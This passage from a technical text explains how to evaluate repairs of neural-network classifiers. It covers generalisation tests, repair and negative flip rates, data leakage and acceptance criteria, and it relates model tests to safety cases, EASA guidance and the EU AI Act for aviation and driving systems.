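A model that is right on every input in its repair set may have learned nothing beyond those inputs. To find out, an engineer has to run it on inputs that played no part in the repair. Suppose the engineer repaired a traffic-sign classifier with photographs in simulated fog of medium density. Four tests move progressively further from that repair set:

| Test | What changes | Example |
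|---|---|---|
| New inputs | Only the photographs | Other signs in the same medium fog |
| New strength | The severity of the same perturbation | Thin fog and dense fog |
| New perturbation | The kind of perturbation | Glare, rain or an adversarial attack |
| New conditions | The dataset or the place of use | Real fog, filmed by another camera in another country |

A repair can pass the test on new inputs and fail all the other tests. The test of strength should include both weaker and stronger corruptions than those used in the repair, since a classifier that has learned to read signs in dense fog may have become worse at reading them in thin fog.

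Papers use "generalisation" for any of these, so a reader has to check which one a paper tested. You and colleagues tested 16 repair methods on new inputs from the same datasets. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports "attack generalization" for repaired language models, but its new texts came from the same six attack methods as the repair set, so this is also a test on new inputs.

Two papers tested new perturbations. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) used one attack to guide each repair and five others to test it. *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing* (Mzoughi, Elshafei and Khomh, 2025) did something similar for adversarial training. It also varied the number of steps in one attack, which is a limited test of attack strength. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto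 and colleagues, 2023) simulated a change in operating conditions. None of the five papers tested whether a repair still works on data from a different source.

### Repair rate and negative flip rate

Two rates measure how a repair changes a model's results on a test set. The repair rate is the share of previously wrong test inputs that the repaired model gets right. The negative flip rate is the share of all test inputs that the original model gets right and the repaired model gets wrong.

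Take the CIFAR-10 model with 4,311 right answers and 689 wrong ones on 5,000 test images. A repair with a repair rate of 10% and a negative flip rate of 1.5% gives these counts:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 4,236 | 75 | 4,311 |
| Wrong before | 69 | 620 | 689 |
| Total | 4,305 | 695 | 5,000 |

The repair corrects 69 images and breaks 75, so accuracy falls from 86.22% to 86.10%. The 10% looks much larger than the 1.5%, but it is a share of a much smaller group. In general:

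change in accuracy = repair rate × (1 − accuracy before) − negative flip rate

The more accurate a model is before repair, the fewer correct answers a repair can break without lowering overall accuracy. At a repair rate of 10%, this model's accuracy falls if the negative flip rate exceeds 1.38%. For a digit classifier that is already 97.9% accurate, the limit is 0.21%.

A model's accuracy can stay almost the same after a repair even though many of its answers change. Editable Training broke 12.45% of the CIFAR-10S answers but also corrected about 36% of the errors. The original model was wrong on about a third of the 10,000 test images, so roughly 1,250 images went from wrong to right and about as many went from right to wrong. A driver or doctor who had learned when to distrust the old model would have to relearn this for the repaired one.

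The denominators need checking here too. The repair-rate formula published by You and colleagues divides by all test inputs, but their results don't fit it. They report a repair rate of 36.91% for a method called Apricot on CIFAR-10. As a share of all 5,000 images, this would be about 1,850 corrections, but the model made only 689 errors. As a share of those errors, it is 254 corrections. Adding these and subtracting the 269 correct answers that Apricot broke gives an accuracy within about 0.01 percentage points of the 85.93% they measured.

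The formula for the attack success rate has a similar problem. After a repair called INNER, the digit classifier got only about 96.6% of test images right, yet the reported attack success rate is 99.70%. An attack can only make correct answers wrong, so these rates were probably also calculated with a smaller denominator than the one in the formula.

### Sixteen repair methods on five datasets

You et al. ran the 16 methods on five image datasets, each with its own model. They sorted the methods into three families: six adjust the whole model, mostly by retraining it; two change particular layers or add to the network's structure; and eight adjust the weights of selected neurons. They gave methods that needed extra data a separate repair set and used a validation set to choose which repaired version to keep. They ran each method three times on each dataset.

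Of the 80 combinations of method and dataset, 63 gave usable results. In five of the others, the method ran but cut accuracy by more than 10%. In the remaining 12, it crashed or did not suit the model or data.

Only 11 of the 63 usable cases corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy, and ten of those 11 came from whole-model methods. The detailed results appear to contain a twelfth such case. This share slightly overstates the repairs' success, because the 63 exclude the five cases that damaged the model most.

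| Family | Average repair rate | Average negative flip rate | Average relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 14.82% | 1.94% | +0.17% |
| Particular layers | 5.99% | 0.94% | −0.50% |
| Selected neurons | 7.32% | 1.72% | −1.01% |

These averages are rough. They do not quite match the detailed results, and each covers a different mix of datasets. One of the two layer methods was run on only two datasets. Still, methods that change the model more tend to correct more errors and break more correct answers, within families as well as between them.

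Three methods on CIFAR-10 show the choice an engineer faces. The counts follow from the published rates:

| Method | Corrected | Broken | Change in attack success rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot (adjusts all weights) | 254 | 269 | −67.85% | 227 hours |
| HUDD (retrains on selected images) | 251 | 239 | +7.79% | 7 hours |
| VERE (adjusts selected neurons) | 4 | 3 | +0.83% | 4 minutes |

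The three runs do not establish that HUDD raises accuracy, because its gain of 0.25 percentage points is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, 0.465 points. Apricot seems to lower accuracy. VERE had almost no effect, so it did almost no harm.

Repair methods generally did worse on larger models. Apricot corrected more than 70% of the errors in an 8-layer digit classifier, 36.91% in the 42-layer CIFAR-10 model and 2.62% in the 69-layer CIFAR-10S model. It ruined the 249-layer ImageNet model, and Arachne corrected only 0.34% of that model's errors. HUDD was an exception, with its largest relative gain in accuracy, 5%, on CIFAR-10S. The data also became harder as the models grew, so size may not be the only cause. The study did not include object detectors or language models.

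A repair aimed at ordinary errors can make a model easier or harder to attack. Apricot cut the attack success rate by about 70% on MNIST but raised it by 6.8% on UTKFace, a set of photographs of faces. Editable Training lowered the rate on both datasets where the method worked. HUDD ranked among the top three for accuracy on four of the five datasets but made attacks more successful on all five, so an engineer who compared only accuracy would tend to choose a method that weakened the model against attacks. You et al. suspect that HUDD overfits to the few failures it learns from.

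One way to reduce the side effects is to keep the old model and combine its predictions with the repaired model's, for instance by averaging the probabilities they give to each label. This requires running both models on every input. You et al. tried five ways of combining them. In the case they describe in detail, Apricot on UTKFace, the combination lowered both the negative flip rate and the attack success rate and kept accuracy fairly high. They also found that Apricot and another repair method, HybridRepair, correct largely different errors, which suggests that combining repairs could help.

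### WARP and the size of the repair set

WARP repairs BERT-type language models, which read a text and choose a label. Hsu and colleagues tested it on BERT and the smaller DistilBERT. In one task, the models decided whether a film review was positive or negative, and in the other, whether one statement followed from another.

Like the constraint-solving methods for images, WARP looks for the smallest change to the weights that meets a list of requirements. It changes the layer just before the last one, which has 768 × 768 weights and leaves the solver much more room than a last layer with two labels. For each text, the gap is the score of the required label minus the highest other score. In each round, WARP chooses a change β that minimises

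(ρ/2)‖β‖² + λ × sum of ξᵢ

subject to two kinds of requirement:

- for each text i to repair: gapᵢ + aᵢ·β + ξᵢ ≥ 1.0
- for each text p to protect: gapₚ + bₚ·β ≥ 0.3

The vectors aᵢ and bₚ describe how each gap responds to small changes in the weights. The non-negative slack ξᵢ allows a repair to fall short in one round, with a penalty. Because the gaps do not respond in exact proportion to larger changes, WARP applies the change, recalculates the vectors and solves again. It stops when every repaired text has a gap of at least 1.0 in the real network, which took four to six rounds in the main experiments.

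Hsu and colleagues report four measures:

| Measure | Texts |
|---|---|
| Repair accuracy | The 47 to 108 adversarial texts to repair |
| Remain accuracy | The 200 or 800 texts to protect |
| General accuracy | 500 or 2,000 other texts that the model got right before the repair |
| Attack generalisation | 222 or 1,207 new adversarial texts from the same six attack methods |

WARP scored 100% on the first two in every experiment. The other two show how well the repairs worked on texts outside the requirements. Fine-tuning all the layers, which the table compares with WARP, also corrected every text in the repair set.

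| Model and task | Attack generalisation, original | After full fine-tuning | After WARP | General accuracy after WARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, reviews | 22.3% | 50.2% | 69.0% | 91.4% |
| BERT, reviews | 23.2% | 56.7% | 64.7% | 92.7% |
| DistilBERT, statements | 37.4% | 36.3% | 44.1% | 83.8% |
| BERT, statements | 39.3% | 40.1% | 47.9% | 86.2% |

General accuracy is measured only on texts that the model got right before the repair, so it starts at 100%. A score of 91.4% therefore means that WARP broke 8.6% of DistilBERT's correct answers on this set. In the statements task, it broke 16.2%. These figures may not hold in ordinary use, because the texts for the review task are Yelp reviews rather than film reviews, and those for the statements task come from the data used to train the model.

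The attack results for statements are also weaker than they look. The task has two possible answers, so random guessing would average about 50%, and both repaired models stayed below that.

Generalisation depended heavily on the number of texts in the repair set. With DistilBERT and 800 protected reviews, Hsu and colleagues found:

| Texts to repair | Attack generalisation | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|
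| 10 | 33.2% | 97.9% |
| 25 | 51.0% | 96.2% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 93.2% |
| 75 | 65.6% | 92.5% |
| 108 | 69.0% | 91.4% |

Protecting more texts had the opposite effect. With all 108 repairs and 2,400 protected reviews, general accuracy rose to 95.8% and attack generalisation fell to 64.3%.

With no protected texts, attack generalisation reached 79.5%, its highest value for this model, but general accuracy fell to 0.8%. The model had probably learned to reverse its answers. Just before the repair it was right on 20.9% of the new adversarial texts, so giving the opposite answer every time would score 79.1% on them and 0% on the texts it used to get right. A high score on texts the model mostly got wrong before is therefore little evidence that a repair generalises, unless the model is also tested on texts it got right.

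WARP also guarantees that the label stays the same within a certain distance of each repaired text, measured on the repaired layer's inputs. For DistilBERT on reviews, the typical new adversarial text was about 37 times the guaranteed distance from the nearest repaired text, so the improvement on new texts is an experimental result that the guarantee does not cover. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, from 87.8% at 20 to 25 times the guaranteed distance to 46.8% beyond 50 times.

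### Repairs tested against other attacks

DeepProv changes the outputs of selected neurons while the model runs, without changing the weights. It records how each neuron responds to ordinary images and to adversarial ones, then shifts the outputs of the neurons whose responses differ most towards their usual values for ordinary images. Ben Hmida and colleagues built a separate repair for each of six attacks and tested each repair on all six.

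The table gives the accuracy of the digit classifier under attack. FGSM is a single-step gradient attack, and APGD-DLR is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. SPSA, Square and SIT are black-box attacks.

| Repair guided by | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | APGD-DLR | Square | SIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 5.89% | 3.50% | 4.14% | 40.56% | 38.43% | 53.33% |
| FGSM | 73.10% | 73.84% | 80.23% | 50.27% | 40.51% | 73.12% |
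| PGD | 73.76% | 74.56% | 79.65% | 49.55% | 39.33% | 70.01% |
| SPSA | 71.21% | 72.45% | 87.54% | 25.21% | 27.56% | 65.12% |
| APGD-DLR | 9.16% | 6.19% | 9.74% | 62.84% | 56.74% | 68.64% |
| Square | 9.03% | 5.90% | 10.45% | 61.68% | 58.30% | 69.41% |
| SIT | 73.15% | 56.82% | 12.16% | 53.01% | 48.23% | 78.68% |

The attacks fall largely into two groups. A repair guided by FGSM, PGD or SPSA works well against all three, and a repair guided by APGD-DLR or Square works against both. A repair guided by an attack in one group helps little against attacks in the other, and sometimes makes accuracy worse. For example, the SPSA repair lowered accuracy under APGD-DLR from 40.56% to 25.21%, and under Square from 38.43% to 27.56%.

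A model's robust accuracy can be no higher than the lowest figure in its row, because an image counts only if every attack fails on it. This limit is 40.51% for the FGSM repair, far below the 73.10% measured with FGSM alone, and 5.90% for the Square repair, hardly better than no repair.

The true figures may be lower still. DeepProv chooses its changes by their effect on adversarial images crafted in advance. If the final tests also used images made to fool the original model, as this procedure suggests, a fresh attack on the repaired model could find more failures. Oddly, the unrepaired classifier does much better under APGD-DLR than under plain PGD, so the APGD-DLR test may have missed many adversarial examples.

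Gains also transferred unevenly on a larger CIFAR-10 model, where the SIT repair cut accuracy under SPSA from 24.05% to 7.24%. On this model, DeepProv needed a separate detector to decide which inputs were adversarial before it changed anything, so the results depend partly on the detector.

### Adversarial training against unseen perturbations

A segmentation model labels every pixel of an image as, for instance, road, car or pedestrian. Its usual score is the mean IoU, the overlap between the predicted and true regions averaged over the classes. Mzoughi and colleagues tested a model trained on Cityscapes, a set of urban street photographs.

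Their tool, SegRMT, uses an evolutionary search to combine noise, blocked-out regions, faulty lines of pixels and missing colours. It keeps the total distortion below a limit and looks for the combination that most reduces the overlap. They then trained separate models on images from SegRMT and from several gradient attacks, and tested each model on all the kinds of image. The figures are mean IoU:

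| Test images | No extra training | Trained on SegRMT | Trained on C&W | Trained on FGSM | Trained on PGD, 10 steps | Trained on PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79.4% | 77.4% | 76.9% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 76.3% |
| SegRMT | 6.4% | 53.8% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| C&W | 21.7% | 68.0% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% |
| FGSM | 11.3% | 49.5% | 53.0% | 66.0% | 65.0% | 62.0% |
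| PGD, 10 steps | 9.4% | 45.0% | 48.6% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 8.5% | 46.0% | 51.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% |

FGSM, PGD and C&W all follow the model's gradients, so training on one and testing on another is a weak test of whether robustness carries over to a new kind of perturbation. A model trained on FGSM images appeared robust when tested on PGD images, but scored 10% on SegRMT images. Training on PGD images made the model slightly worse on SegRMT images than no adversarial training did.

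Only the SegRMT-trained model scored above 10% on SegRMT images. It also scored 45% to 68% on the gradient attacks, but every model trained on gradient attacks did better on each of them. (The paper's abstract gives 53.8% as the model's score on other attacks, but that is its score on SegRMT images.) Training on a varied mixture of distortions may give broader protection than training on gradient attacks, but weaker protection against each gradient attack.

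The evidence is limited to one model and one dataset. The test images also appear to be fixed collections, so it seems nobody generated new attacks against the retrained models. The PGD attack was crude, because each step moved every pixel value by 0.08, which is most of the 0.09 bound. This may be why 40 steps did little more damage than ten, and it makes comparing them a poor test of strength.

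Other studies support this. Models retrained with RobOT did badly on images from unfamiliar generators, and Patch Gaussian augmentation brought little improvement on ImageNet-C̄. Adversarial training can improve robustness to perturbations that resemble those in training, but an engineer should not assume it helps against others without testing.

### Repairing without breaking anything at Fujitsu

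Some customers will not accept any new errors. Nakagawa and colleagues tried to meet this requirement at Fujitsu with a classifier that sorts images of cars into seven classes for possible use in security systems. They divided 10,186 images into training, validation, repair and test sets.

The repair tool NeuRecoverLite selects weights that affect failing inputs more than passing ones, then searches for better values for them. It scores each candidate by adding the share of failures it corrects to α times the share of protected images it keeps correct. Under a strict setting, a candidate scores zero if it gets any protected image wrong.

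They distinguish two standards. A repair meets the looser one if overall accuracy does not fall. It meets the stricter one if no image of the kind under repair goes from right to wrong. They tried 66 combinations of settings, ran each ten times and obtained these results on the test images:

| Images to repair | Accuracy did not fall | No image of this kind broken |
|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden cars | Yes | No |
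| Front and back views | Yes | Yes, with a small gain in accuracy |
| Front and back views after a simulated change in the data | Yes | Yes, with an even smaller gain |

In the last experiment, front and back views were rare during training but common by the time of the repair. This is the closest these studies come to a test under new operating conditions, although the images came from the same collection.

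When Nakagawa and colleagues tried to avoid any new errors on both the training and the test data, they typically corrected one image or none. Errors on partly hidden cars were harder to repair safely, probably because the hidden part can be any size and in any place.

Protecting more images did not always help. Doubling the number from 500 to 1,000 led to more new errors, because the score uses the share of protected images that the model still gets right. With α at 6, the penalty for breaking one image is 6/500, or 0.012, with 500 protected images but only 0.006 with 1,000, so the search became more likely to accept a change that broke one. Anyone who enlarges the protected set should raise α in proportion or use the strict setting.

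The successful cases do not guarantee that a repair will generalise. Nakagawa and colleagues searched for suitable settings by hand and report the cases with the fewest new errors on the test data. With so many runs, some repairs may have caused no new errors partly by luck. Nakagawa and colleagues also say that preventing new errors on unknown data is inherently difficult.

### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when information from the final test influences the repair. The test then partly measures how well the repair fits those particular inputs. A study by You and colleagues identifies faults of this kind in two evaluations, including that of DeepRepair, by Yu and colleagues. The study also reports, based on interviews with practitioners, that inconsistent evaluation is one reason companies do not adopt repair methods.

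Even a partial leak of test failures into the repair set can look like a strong result. If the repair set contains 200 of the CIFAR-10 model's 689 test failures, memorising only those 200 gives a repair rate of 29%, about twice the average that You and colleagues found for the best family.

Leakage can happen even when no image appears in both sets. Suppose an engineer makes 20 repaired versions of a model, none better or worse than the original overall, and each changes 144 answers on the 5,000 test images. Each change is as likely to correct an error as to introduce one. If the versions vary independently, the best of the 20 will, on average, get about 22 more images right than the original by chance, a gain of 0.45 percentage points. That is larger than HUDD's gain on the same dataset.

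Information about the test perturbation can also leak into a repair. If the engineer tunes a repair until the model withstands a held-out attack, that attack can no longer show whether the repair generalises to unseen attacks, even if every test image is new. The same applies to corruption types, simulators and weather conditions. The engineer has to keep at least one of each kind that matters out of development altogether.

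Repeated testing is harder to avoid. Each time a repair fails the final test, the engineer makes the next attempt knowing what failed. A team that expects several rounds should divide its test data in advance and use a fresh part for each round.

### Accepting a repair

An engineer can decide whether to accept a repair as follows:

1. **Set the rules first.** Before starting the repair, write down the failure to correct, the test sets and the limits for acceptance. Put the final test data where the repair software cannot read it.
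2. **Choose one version.** Compare candidates on the validation set only, and pick a single set of weights. An average over several runs describes the method, but only one of the resulting models will go into the car.
3. **Compare the old and new models on the same inputs.** Fill in the table of right and wrong answers before and after, and report the counts as well as the percentages.
4. **Test at all four distances.** Include weaker and stronger versions of the perturbation, at least one perturbation that works differently, and data from a new source.
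5. **Examine the broken answers.** Count them separately for each class and condition, and have people look at the dangerous ones.
6. **Repeat the earlier robustness work.** Run new attacks against the repaired weights, and redo any proofs.
7. **Test the installed version.** If the engineers compress the model for the car's hardware, the compressed model is the one to test.

For the classifier repaired in medium fog, the limits might look like this:

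| Test | Accept if |
|---|---|
| New signs in medium fog | Repair rate of at least 30% |
| Thin and dense fog | Repair rate of at least 15% in each, and no loss of accuracy |
| Glare, rain and a new attack | No loss of accuracy |
| Real fog from another region | Accuracy higher than before |
| Clear photographs | Negative flip rate of at most 0.2% |
| Stop signs in any condition | None changes from right to "speed limit" |

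The numbers are only examples, and the right ones depend on the harm each error could cause. Stop signs need their own limit because new errors in one class may barely change the overall negative flip rate.

The test sets also have to be large enough to support the decision. If the old model failed on only 50 of the foggy test photographs and the repair corrects ten of them, the measured repair rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 34%. This is harder to narrow for accurate models because they produce few failures. If the old model classified 300 stop signs correctly and the repaired model still does, the repair could still cause errors on about 1% of such signs.

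To check whether a repair changed overall accuracy, the engineer can compare the number of answers it corrected with the number it broke. If the repair had no real effect on accuracy, the difference between these numbers would have a standard deviation of about the square root of their sum. In the example with 69 corrected and 75 broken, the sum is 144 and the standard deviation is about 12, so a difference of six is well within chance. The result is therefore not good evidence that the repair made the model better or worse overall, even though it changed 144 answers.

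If a repair corrects the target failure but breaks too much else, the engineer can protect more inputs during the repair, combine the old and new models by voting, or go back to the old model and restrict its use. Each option produces a different system, which needs its own test on data that the first attempt did not use.

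## Using the results in a safety case

A repaired model can pass every acceptance test and still be unsafe, because the tests may measure the wrong thing or the limits may be too loose. Engineers use a safety case to connect test results to safety. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Tests, proofs and repair records supply some of the evidence, and engineers have to explain in the argument why they are enough, given how the rest of the system works.

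Someone outside the development team often judges the result. Tambon and colleagues cite a definition of certification as a procedure in which a third party gives written assurance that a product meets specified requirements. A classifier can therefore meet a requirement about 8-step pixel changes and still fail in fog if nobody wrote a requirement about fog.

### From a hazard to a threshold

A benchmark from Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, shows how engineers can derive a requirement. Ladner and colleagues describe the benchmark's three convolutional networks, which estimate a component's remaining useful life from sensor readings taken over time. The networks were trained on data recording how mechanical components degraded during flight.

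Suppose an airline uses such a network to decide when to replace a bearing. The software checks the estimate every 10 flight hours and raises an alarm when it falls below 100 hours. Maintenance staff then need 30 flight hours to arrange the replacement. With these invented numbers, the steps are:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A worn bearing stays in service and fails in flight |
| System requirement | The alarm comes at least 30 flight hours before the bearing wears out |
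| Model requirement | The network never overestimates remaining life by more than 60 hours |
| Measure | Largest overestimate for each test recording, with and without sensor noise |
| Threshold | At most 40 hours without added noise, and at most 20 more when noise changes the readings by up to 5% |
| Test or proof | Compare the estimates with bearings run until they wore out, then try to prove the noise limit for each recording |

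The limit of 60 hours comes from the rest of the system:

100 − 10 − 30 = 60

If the network never overestimates by more than 60 hours, its estimate must be below 100 once the bearing has less than 40 hours left. The next check comes within 10 hours, which leaves staff the 30 hours they need.

Only overestimates cause this hazard, since an underestimate leads to an early replacement. An average error would be a poor measure here because it counts both equally and can hide a single overestimate of 90 hours.

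The 5% noise level needs evidence too. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its guidance on machine learning, expects perturbations in stability tests to represent the model's operational design domain, the conditions in which the developer intends the model to work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a tabular format for defining that domain because EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define it.

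### The three Collins Aerospace properties

The benchmark has three kinds of property:

| Property | Range in the benchmark | Example for the bearing |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Changes of 5% to 40% in 2 to 16 inputs | Noise raises the estimate by at most 20 hours |
| Monotonicity | Shifts of 5% to 20% from a given point | When a vibration reading rises, the estimate does not |
| If-then | Stated input ranges of various widths | If vibration and temperature are both very high, the estimate is below 100 hours |

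Robustness and monotonicity are local properties, so each proof covers only inputs near one recorded point. A proof of an if-then property covers every input within its stated ranges, even those unlike any recorded point.

The engineer needs all three properties because a useless network can satisfy some of them. For example, a network that always answers "500 hours" is perfectly robust, and its estimate never rises when vibration does, but it fails the if-then property. Even a network that satisfies all three may be inaccurate, so the engineer still has to compare its estimates with how long real bearings last.

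The robustness range also limits which faults a proof covers. If a sensor contributes 40 readings to the input and its calibration drifts, all 40 change together. A proof that allows changes to only 16 inputs does not cover this drift, even if it allows each of those 16 to change by 40%.

### What the proofs leave open

Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, wanted to verify properties over all inputs, but to make this practical they replaced each global property with local ones around the points in the test dataset. They combined abstract interpretation, which calculates bounds on the output, with a search for counterexamples in simulation. They left it to future work to show experimentally that local proofs are an adequate substitute and to set mathematical limits on the approximation. A bearing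 that wears unusually may produce readings far from every test point, where no local proof applies.

Even a proof over all inputs would concern only the network. The safety case also needs evidence that:

- the sensors measure the right bearing and the software processes their readings correctly
- the training and test data include the ways in which bearings wear out in service
- staff receive the alarm and act on it in time
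- the aircraft can cope if a bearing fails anyway.

A safety case also depends on the model's stated use. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023) summarises a project in which EASA and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a bearing-life estimator whose output supports maintenance on the ground. Ladner and colleagues mention that such estimates could also inform pilots in flight. An underestimate might then lead a pilot to divert unnecessarily, so the airline would need new requirements and a new safety case, even for the same network. EASA and Collins Aerospace also concluded that formal methods need further development before they can handle high-dimensional models.

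### What standards and law require

Older safety standards fit neural networks poorly. Tambon and colleagues explain that ISO 26262, for road vehicles, deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic components. DO-178C, for airborne software, requires tests of the conditions that contribute to each decision in the code, but a network's behaviour does not come from written conditions. ISO 21448, also for road vehicles, fits better because it covers hazards that arise without any fault, as in the Tempe crash, but it gives no strict criteria for problems such as adversarial examples.

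Four newer documents deal with AI more directly. None sets a numerical threshold for robustness:

| Document | Status | How the threshold is left open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles | Voluntary specification, published in 2024 | The developer derives it from the vehicle's safety requirements |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2, on formal methods for neural networks | Voluntary international standard, published in 2023 | The user chooses the property and range to prove |
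| EASA's machine-learning guidance, Issue 02 | Guidance, published in March 2024 | The applicant defines and documents acceptable levels |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but not yet in application for high-risk systems | The system must reach an "appropriate" level |

ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI errors that could make a vehicle behave dangerously and includes guidance on building an assurance argument. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full international standard. ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to select and apply formal methods to robustness properties, but a developer could follow it closely and still choose a perturbation set too small to be useful in practice.

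### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

EASA separates two kinds of evidence that this field usually groups together as robustness. Stability concerns ordinary variation in use, such as sensor noise, and the applicant has to check it throughout the intended operating conditions. EASA uses "robustness" for adverse conditions, such as snow or fog for a camera, and the applicant should also test adversarial examples and inputs from outside the intended conditions. EASA considers formal methods promising for this, but Issue 02 describes them as limited to local evaluations.

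EASA also wants a limit on how much worse a model may do in operation than during development. One classical limit on this gap uses the number of training examples, N, and a measure of the model's complexity called the VC dimension, d:

gap < √((d × log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N)

Here δ is the permitted chance that the limit is wrong. If d and N are both one million and δ is 0.05, the formula allows a gap of 83 percentage points, which is too large to be useful as safety evidence. With 100 million examples, it still allows 23 points. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large networks, and points to limits based on a large test set instead. The sampling bound is a simple example of the latter and does not depend on the number of weights.

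The guidance is likely to change. EASA (2026) has proposed an Issue 03 that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no human present, and it took comments until 12 August. In November 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, in response to the AI Act. A second proposal will link these specifications to existing aviation regulations, according to EASA's comments in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

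In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) recommends providing more evidence when the risk is higher or people rely more heavily on the system. A tool may need no separate qualification if staff check its output fully and independently. If staff act on the bearing estimate without such a check, the developer would have to provide more evidence.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

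The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, which reproduces part of the AI Act's explanatory text, says that the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and that the instructions should declare the expected level of performance. A developer would therefore have to justify a perturbation bound of 8/255 for the intended use, and could not rely on its being common in papers.

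*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to performance. Such disruptions include more than adversarial examples, so a high AutoAttack score would be only part of the evidence.

These requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. The new dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, are:

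- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or biometrics
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that fall under the safety laws in section A of the Act's Annex I.

Cars and aircraft come under section B of that annex, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly. Instead, the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors, which is why EASA's proposal responds to the Act.

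Harmonised standards may eventually define "appropriate" more precisely. A high-risk system that conforms to them is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. However, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which was updated that month.

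### Why a failure rate is not an accident rate

Even with a good threshold for the model, an engineer cannot use its failure rate as the system's accident rate. The two are connected by a calculation of this form:

accidents per km = dangerous situations per km × chance that perception fails × chance that nothing else prevents the accident

The probability of a dangerous perception failure depends on how misses are distributed across frames, as well as on the failure rate per frame. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, and the danger arises only if it misses the same pedestrian ten times in a row. If the misses were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.01 to the power 10, or 10⁻²⁰. If the detector instead found 99% of pedestrians in every frame and never found the other 1%, its failure rate per frame would be the same, but the probability of ten misses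 in a row would be 1%. Successive frames show almost the same scene, so misses tend to come in runs, and multiplying the per-frame rates can greatly underestimate the risk.

A second sensor can help, but it helps less if it tends to miss the same pedestrians as the first. If the camera system never detects 1% of pedestrians and a radar system independently misses 2%, the two together miss only 0.02%. If the radar instead misses half of the pedestrians that the camera misses, the two together miss 0.5%, which is 25 times as many. Detecting a pedestrian may not be enough, because the software still has to predict where the pedestrian will go, which the software in the Tempe crash failed to do.

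Exposure matters just as much. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car once per 1,000 km in a city and once per 100,000 km on a motorway. If 0.02% of these pedestrians go undetected by both sensors, a dangerous miss occurs about once every 5 million km in the city and once every 500 million km on the motorway. The same model can therefore be acceptable on one type of road and not on another. Some of these misses will not cause a collision, because the driver brakes or the pedestrian steps back.

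### Comparing model tests with system tests

In the simulated driving experiment by Schreier and colleagues, the correlation between average precision and collisions was 0.903, so a straight line based on average precision would account for about 82% (0.903²) of the variation in collisions between detectors. The lower correlation reported by Liao and colleagues leaves about half the variation unexplained.

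An engineer who relies on a model-level score can also misjudge a particular change. For example, the training method of Liao and colleagues reduced collisions but lowered the detection score. Neither study tested cars in live traffic or provided a way to estimate accidents on real roads from a detection score.

System-level tests cannot replace model-level tests, because serious accidents are rare. By the sampling bound, a car would have to drive about 300 million km without a fatal accident to show, at 95% confidence, that it has fewer than one per 100 million km. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 50 km/h without stopping would need almost seven years to cover that distance, and after any software change, the distance already driven might no longer count as evidence. Model-level tests can find failures much faster, and system-level tests can show which of those failures matter.

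### What to rerun after a change

The safety case should record which evidence depends on which part of the system, so that engineers know what to repeat:

| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Repair or retraining | The repair acceptance protocol, all proofs that the safety case relies on, and system tests |
| Compression or conversion for the installed hardware | Comparison with the original model's outputs, robustness tests on the installed version, and affected proofs |
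| New sensor or image processing | Measurement of real noise, model tests with the new inputs, and tests of how sensors fail together |
| New region, season or type of road | Exposure estimates, coverage of operating conditions, and tests on fresh data from those conditions |
| New alarm limit or braking rule | Calculation of the model threshold, and system tests |
| New use of the output | The whole chain, starting with the hazards |

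An old proof remains true when operating conditions change, but it can become less relevant. If bearings start to operate in a hotter climate, a proof about noise around the old recordings still holds for the same network, but few of the new readings may be close to those recordings.

In other cases, the old results remain valid but the threshold changes. If arranging a replacement starts to take 50 flight hours instead of 30, the largest acceptable overestimate falls from 60 hours to 40. A previously measured overestimate of 55 hours is then unacceptable, and engineers can determine this without running the network again.

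EASA warns that improving the data or the training after a test may invalidate the test set, so the developer may need a new, independent one. Its guidance also requires applicants to check changes made after training, including pruning (removing parts of the network) and storing weights with fewer bits. Evidence for a model that continues to learn in operation could become outdated after every update, and EASA currently does not accept such models.

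### What runtime monitoring can add

A runtime monitor checks the system during use and triggers a response, such as an alarm or a handover, when something looks wrong. It can measure how much an input, such as a camera image, differs from the training data. It can also compare readings from different sensors, or check whether successive outputs are consistent.

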